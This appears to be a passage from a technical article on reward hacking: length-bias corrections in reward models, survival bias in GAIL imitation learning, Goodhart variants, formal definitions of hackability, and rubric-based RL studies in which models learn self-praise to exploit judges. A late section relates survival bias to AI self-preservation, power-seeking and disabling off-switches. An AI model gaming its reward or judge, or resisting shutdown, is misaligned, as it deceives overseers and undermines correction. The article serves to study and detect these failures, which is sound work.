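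Lamparth and colleagues also prove that measurements on the outputs of both trained policies are enough to tell the outcomes apart. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes are classified by changes between those two policies. The measurements require a good estimate of the true reward and a list of unwanted features, and they can rule out substitution only for the features on the list.

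Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, none of which has enough reported evidence to establish success in this sense. For five of them, true reward fell in at least one setting, though in two of those cases the fall appeared only in the team's own tests. Another twelve have reported improvements in trained policies, but not enough other features were measured.

### Corrections that look different once answers compete

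A simpler experiment shows the same gap between a test score and its use. Lamparth and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt with a small language model, then used each of five reward models to select the highest-scoring answer. They compared two length corrections. One, published by Huang and colleagues in 2025, fits a smooth curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it from the reward. The other, from Fein and colleagues, removes a length direction.

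The table shows the absolute correlation between length and reward, averaged over the five reward models. AlpacaEval is a set of general instructions, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Correction | Across all AlpacaEval prompts | Within each AlpacaEval prompt | Within each GSM8K prompt | Accuracy of chosen GSM8K answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.103 | 0.076 | 62.1% |
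| Subtracting a curve | 0.037 | 0.116 | 0.096 | 61.2% |
| Removing a direction | – | 0.035 | 0.007 | 62.8% |

Subtracting the curve almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length across all prompts, which is the method's aim. But reward models are never used to choose between answers to different prompts, and among answers to the same prompt the correlation became slightly stronger. On AlpacaEval, four of the five corrected reward models now favoured shorter answers, and on GSM8K all five favoured longer ones.

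The differences in accuracy are small, and the researchers left the curve's strength setting at its default. Fein and Lamparth also developed the method that did better, so an independent comparison would be useful. Their method did poorly with AllenAI-Llama-8B on AlpacaEval, where the corrected choices won only 46% of comparisons with the uncorrected ones.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows a similar gap. It trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the trained model implies a reward that is a sum over tokens. In earlier work that Lamparth and colleagues review, this implied reward was only weakly related to length on the original preference data, but much more strongly on the model's own answers. When researchers added a length penalty, in 11 of 12 settings length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the implied reward on the model's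 own answers.

### Testing a length correction

A developer can combine these checks as follows:

1. **Train on length alone.** Use Singhal and colleagues' formula, set L to the average length of answers from the model trained on the full reward, and keep the KL penalty. Have the same judge assess the longest of eight answers from the starting model. If the length-only model wins as often as the fully trained one, the win rate is not evidence that the reward model taught quality. For summed step rewards, give every step the same positive score instead, and record both the number of steps and their length.

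2. **Compare answers of similar length.** Group answers from before and after training by length, and report how much of the improvement remains within groups and how many answers each group contains. For the reward model itself, measure the correlation with length among answers to the same prompt. Report its accuracy separately for pairs in which the better answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter, and include both maths and open-ended prompts.

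3. **Retrain with the corrected reward.** Use several penalty strengths, including zero, with several seeds each, and at least two starting models from different families. If a weak penalty improves the true reward and a strong one lowers it, the strong one went too far. If every strength lowers it, the penalty is probably removing something useful along with the excess words. Choosing the best of many sampled answers is a cheaper first check, but it doesn't replace training.

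4. **Check the scale of the reward.** Report the standard deviation of the scores on the same answers before and after the correction. If it changes much, rescale the corrected reward or adjust β, and train again.

5. **Track features that the correction did not target.** Choose them before training, and measure them on the outputs of the models trained with and without the correction. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and their results also call for a test in which the model writes its own answers. A developer who had checked only answer length and MMLU accuracy would have approved the λ = 8 models.

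## Is survival bias a case of Goodhart's law, specification gaming or reward hacking?

Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution a new type of reward hacking. Survival bias could also be called a case of reward hacking, Goodhart's law or specification gaming, and the choice affects what a designer tries next. A designer who blames a looping agent on a weak discriminator will collect more demonstrations or train a better classifier. With GAIL's reward, neither removes the incentive, because the average bonus for surviving is largest when the imitation is perfect. A designer who instead blames the zero reward after the episode ends can correct it in a few lines of code. But that would not have stopped the spacecraft from hovering near its landing pad in fixed-length episodes, where the learned reward itself was probably at fault.

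### Four variants of Goodhart's law and two proxies

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four variants:

- **Regressional:** the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest proxy values also selects for noise.
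- **Extremal:** optimisation pushes the proxy to values where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit.
- **Causal:** whoever optimises the proxy changes something that linked it to the goal.
- **Adversarial:** another agent, with goals of its own, breaks the relationship.

Survival bias involves two proxies for imitation. The learning algorithm optimises the learned reward during training. Afterwards, researchers optimise the benchmark score by choosing the formulas and settings that score well.

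The regressional variant of Goodhart's law describes benchmark scores fairly well. Manheim and Garrabrant include a case where the proxy has an additional cause that the optimiser ignores. A Hopper score has two causes, moving like the expert and staying up, so choosing the highest-scoring formula selects partly for survival. In the large comparison by Orsini and colleagues, GAIL's formula lost its lead once the absorbing state had a learned reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional variant as seemingly the easiest to beat, using Bayesian reasoning. If a score is the sum of the true value and independent noise, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, a score of 2 indicates a true value of 1 on average. On Hopper, one can subtract the survival points. The variant describes the learned reward poorly, because a bonus of 0.693 per step does not shrink with more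 data as noise would.

Extremal Goodhart applies when duration is used as a proxy on Hopper, because a robot that lasts the full 1,000 steps may be standing still. It does not apply to goal tasks, because the incentive there is wrong from the start. In the three-state example, a single detour earns more reward than the expert's path.

In Hopper, hopping well keeps the robot up, and staying up earns points. If training acts on staying up directly, the points are no longer evidence that the robot hops well. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an intermediary intervention. The term fits both proxies, because a researcher who picks a positive reward formula also raises benchmark scores by keeping the robot up. The remedy is to hold the intermediary constant, as fixed-length episodes do.

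The learned reward best fits the cobra effect, a form of adversarial Goodhart named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Here, a regulator rewards an agent according to a metric, and the agent changes a cause of the metric that was constant when the regulator chose the metric. For GAIL, that cause is episode length, which the theory behind its reward treats as fixed. This explanation covers goal tasks as well as Hopper, and it suggests making the reward account for how an episode ends.

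The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law treats the policy as an agent with goals, though one could equally see the policy as a product of selection. For benchmark scores, the adversarial variant would mean that researchers chose tasks because survival inflates the results, but the bias inflates them even without that intent.

The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that "adversarial", one of the four categories, is too broad to be very useful and that regressional errors don't seem to be what the original law was about. If the law excludes regressional errors, survival points in a benchmark score are a measurement error and not a Goodhart effect.

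*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the probability of very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal. A constant positive reward roughly illustrates both forms. With further training, a motionless Hopper gets no better at hopping, while an agent that sometimes completed a goal-reaching task can stop completing it altogether.

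### Formal definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define hackability as a relation between two reward functions. A pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Suppose a robot can clean three rooms that its owner values equally. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

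A constant reward is unhackable, Skalse and colleagues note, because it gives every policy the same return. Their tasks continue forever, so this applies to survival bias only if the absorbing state also pays the constant. If it pays zero, the return grows with episode length, and the answer depends on the task:

- In CartPole, the true reward is also one point per step, so the two rewards always agree and the pair is unhackable.
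- On Hopper, the constant ranks standing still for 1,000 steps above hopping at the expert's speed for 500 steps and then falling. The true scores are about 1,000 and 1,790, so the pair is hackable.
- In a gridworld with a goal, the constant ranks wandering above finishing, so the pair is hackable.

"Unhackable" does not mean useful. On HalfCheetah, where all episodes have the same length, a constant reward is unhackable and teaches the agent nothing.

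The definition is also very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically. The argument is simplest for policies that can choose at random, at the start of an episode, between the best policy and the worst one:

1. Suppose two rewards never disagree, so they share a best policy and a worst policy. Let λ be the probability of choosing the best.
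2. Any other policy π has the same true return as the mixture with λ = α, and the same proxy return as the mixture with λ = β.
3. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would beat π under one reward and lose to it under the other.
4. So α = β for every policy, and the rankings are the same.

Almost any learned reward is therefore hackable, even if a designer has corrected its survival bias. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

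*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulator, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys under ordinary human driving. But cars trained to maximise average speed block the on-ramps, which speeds up traffic on the highway and leaves the cars on the ramps stuck. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

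The table applies both definitions to a constant positive reward, with zero reward after the episode ends.

| Task and true reward | Hackable (Skalse and colleagues) | Correlated proxy (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Reward hacking (Laidlaw and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, +1 per step | No | Yes, r = 1 | No |
| Hopper, survival plus speed | Yes | Usually, if the base policy sometimes falls | Depends on the base policy |
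| Gridworld, +1 for reaching the goal | Yes | Yes, r ≈ 0.30 | Yes |
| Gridworld, −1 per step until the goal | Yes | No, r = −1 | Does not apply |

Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the same reward is harmless in CartPole and hacked in a gridworld. On Hopper, whether the agent is reward hacking depends on which policy it is compared with. The constant-reward agent in Kostrikov and colleagues' experiment outscored behavioural cloning, so it was not hacking relative to that policy, but it was hacking relative to the robot that hops for 500 steps and falls.

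The gridworld correlation of 0.30 assumes γ = 0.99 and a base policy that reaches the goal in ten steps. A share A = 0.0956 of its occupancy is then on the grid, and a share q = 0.0091 is on the step that reaches the goal, which gives

r = √[q(1 − A)/(A(1 − q))] ≈ 0.30

The constant reward correlates positively with the true reward because the step that reaches the goal is a step on the grid and so earns both, while the absorbing state earns neither. Yet the constant reward ranks slow routes above fast ones, which reverses the true reward's ranking. A proxy can therefore correlate with the true reward across steps and still rank policies in the opposite order.

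The last two rows describe the same task with the same best policy, and differ only in how the true reward is written. With a time penalty, the constant is the true reward with its sign reversed. Laidlaw and colleagues say that optimising such a reward is arguably not hacking, because it was never a good proxy. However the true reward is written, the designer has the same problem if the agent never finishes.

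Their definition also leads to a remedy, which penalises a policy for visiting state-action pairs that the base policy rarely visits. The penalised objective is

J(π, R̃) − σ√(1 − r²) · √χ²

Here J is the proxy return multiplied by 1 − γ, σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy, and χ² measures how far apart the two occupancy measures are. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound implying that any policy that scores higher than the base policy on this objective also has a higher true return. In the gridworld above, wandering forever raises J by 3.08σ, but the penalty is at least 3.11σ, which narrowly outweighs the gain. Setting the penalty this precisely requires knowing r, and therefore the true reward. Giving the agent the constant in the absorbing state removes the whole gain from wandering and doesn't require knowing either.

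The penalty works better on state-action occupancy than on action probabilities, which RLHF usually penalises. In simulated insulin dosing, the base policy's true reward was −72.6 thousand. Penalties on action probabilities gave −73.4 thousand and −74.8 thousand, while a penalty on occupancy gave −47.6 thousand. Small changes in dosing had added up to very different glucose levels. Similarly, an agent might act like the expert on every square except the one next to the goal and never finish.

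### Looping, pausing and ending early

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers assumed the score would reflect finishing the race and used the game in an internal benchmark. The boat learned to go in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly. OpenAI had therefore relied on both kinds of proxy, a training reward and a benchmark score.

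DeepMind (2020) attributes the loop to reward shaping, the practice of giving extra rewards on the way to a goal. Shaping can change the best policy unless it is potential-based. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. These rewards cancel along the way, so the agent gains nothing by going in a loop.

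A constant bonus c nearly has this form, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. The absorbing state gives zero reward, so its Φ must be zero, and the last step of an episode should then give a reward of c/(1 − γ). For GAIL at D = ½ and γ = 0.99, that final reward would be 69.3, but the agent gets 0.693. Survival bias therefore amounts to a shaping reward without its final reward. A learned absorbing reward supplies that missing amount one step at a time.

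That correction would not necessarily stop the boat, whose loop looks similar but needs a different fix. The boat's reward comes from hitting particular targets, and a constant reward would not favor hitting them.

A program that paused Tetris is closer to imitation learning, because it took its objective from a demonstration. In *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013), one program analysed a person's play to find which values in the console's memory tended to rise, and a second searched for button presses that raised them. In Tetris, the second program paused the game just before losing and left it paused. Pausing probably gained nothing under this objective, but losing would have scored worse. The program was avoiding a loss, whereas a wandering GAIL agent collects a reward for each step.

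Agents can also end an episode to escape penalties, as when AIRL's reward encourages simulated vehicles to crash. Learning a reward for the absorbing state addresses this case, because ending the episode no longer guarantees the agent zero reward from then on.

### Design error or gaming?

Survival bias can be called a design error because it is in the reward formula before any training. GAIL's published objective is to match the expert's occupancy measure, not to prolong episodes, and a looping agent fails to match it. On this view, the code departs from the objective, and correcting the code is ordinary debugging.

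Survival bias is present in the reward before training, but so are the flaws behind other cases of specification gaming. In the boat-racing case, the reward function already gave more reward for circling than for finishing before any agent had learned to circle, and OpenAI describes the case as a misspecified reward function. An incentive also has no effect until a policy is optimised against the reward. An untrained policy has not learned to loop for reward, and in the three-state example even an optimal policy would not loop at a discount factor below 0.73.

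Much of this disagreement is about whether the objective is the one in the code or the one in the paper. A looping agent meets only the first. It seems clearest to call the incentive a design error and the behaviour it produces specification gaming, and to use "reward hacking" only with a stated definition and reference policy. Common usage is looser. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists several synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking, including specification gaming and reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the source of its reward.

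Experiments can settle the practical question even where the terms remain in dispute:

| Finding | Classification | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour stops when only the treatment of endings changes | Reward bias, a design error | The reward after the ending, or the episode length |
| The behaviour continues in fixed-length episodes and earns a high learned reward | Specification gaming; also reward hacking if the true return falls below the reference policy's | The demonstrations, the discriminator, or the penalty for leaving familiar states |
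| An agent trained on a constant reward scores as well as the full method | A Goodhart effect on the benchmark | The task or the measure of imitation; the learned reward may be sound |

More than one row can apply. On Hopper, a method may have a survival bias and a benchmark that rewards it.

### Being paid to survive and surviving for another purpose

Survival bias can sound like self-preservation, the concern that an AI system might resist shutdown because it could not pursue its goals afterwards. Skalse and colleagues discuss this concern in connection with reward functions, citing a proof that optimal policies tend to seek power in most environments and for most rewards, and mentioning that a system might disable its off-switch. They add that nobody had yet rigorously established that power-seeking makes even slight errors in a reward potentially catastrophic.

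In both survival bias and instrumental survival, an agent avoids an ending because it would then lose future reward. With survival bias, the agent gets that reward merely for continuing, whereas with instrumental survival it has to continue so that it can earn the reward by doing something else.

A gridworld where reaching either the goal or lava ends the episode can distinguish survival bias from survival as a means to a goal. An agent that gets a constant reward for each step avoids both the goal and the lava. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal avoids the lava, because it would otherwise miss the goal, but enters the goal as soon as it can. If the absorbing state also gives the constant reward, the first agent becomes indifferent to whether the episode ends, while the second still avoids the lava.

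A GAIL agent that loops is not evidence that AI systems preserve themselves for the sake of other goals, because a policy can respond to a per-step bonus without representing shutdown at all. In Hopper, for example, the agent observes only positions and velocities. Correcting the bonus is not evidence against such self-preservation either, since the incentive for it comes from the rest of the reward.

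If an agent avoids shutdown, a researcher should check whether its training rewarded it for lasting longer. Retraining the agent without that reward, or with an equal reward after shutdown, would test this explanation. If the agent still avoided shutdown, an instrumental motive would be more plausible, though the agent could also have learned the habit from its training data.

### Which ablations carry over to rubric-based training

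A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a prompt. In rubric-based training, a language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted result becomes the reward. Like other rewards that score whole answers, it has no per-step reward to remove. Replacing it with a constant would not reveal a bias, because GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Researchers can still isolate a suspected bias or change the judge.

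Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add a known bias to the reward in a test environment called CHERRL:

biased reward = clean judge's score + 0.5b

Here b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and 0 otherwise. A control run omits the bonus. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B with each of four such features on two datasets, and hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

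On HealthBench's health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after the control run. It scored 44.4 when training added a bonus for particular words, 43.2 for phrases of blessing and 36.1 for self-praise. If the base policy is the untrained model and the benchmark score is the true reward, only the self-praise run counts as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because only that run scored below the untrained model. The other two scored slightly above it, so without the control run they would look like modest successes. Wang, Hao and colleagues count all three as hacking because they look for a bonus that grows while the clean score stalls or falls.

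A general benchmark can miss the problem. After training on the instruction-following dataset, the self-praise model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for the control. But it scored higher than the control, 10.5 to 8.5, on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers by comparing them. The judge may have had the same bias that the self-praise model had learned to exploit.

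Training on the bias b alone, as Singhal and colleagues did with length, would be the closest counterpart to a constant reward. CHERRL's reward always includes the clean score, so it does not show how well a model could do when trained only on the bias.

The more a feature correlated with good answers early in training, the sooner it led to hacking. On HealthBench, phrases of blessing were about as common in successful answers as in others, and hacking began at step 68. The odds of self-praise were about 43% lower in successful answers, and hacking began at step 460. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it suggests that agents would exploit survival early on tasks such as Hopper, where survival accompanies success from the start.

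Wang, Hao and colleagues built an AI agent to find these starting points automatically. It compares answers from different stages of training without seeing the clean scores. Its estimates were off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three runs. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison does not measure false alarms.

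In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) changed the judge instead, training the same model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. On medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

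Frontier judges also compared the original model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. A better judge cannot fix this, just as a better discriminator cannot fix a formula that rewards survival.

In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight is on criteria that reward including something. An extra sentence can therefore earn points but will rarely lose any, much like an extra reasoning step whose score is never negative. The trained model's answers became much longer and contained more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between these changes and the rubrics as a correlation, and suggest testing it by changing the weights, which would correspond to changing a reward's sign.

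Asking three frontier models to check every criterion is expensive, so the paper also proposes a cheaper signal. The method generates answers with the rubric in the prompt, then measures how much less probable the model makes those answers when the rubric is absent. This gap shrinks as training makes the model's ordinary answers resemble its rubric-guided ones. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the three frontier models' score peaked. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising past that peak, so it did not show when to stop training. Each set-up had only one training seed, so the exact timing of these peaks may not repeat.
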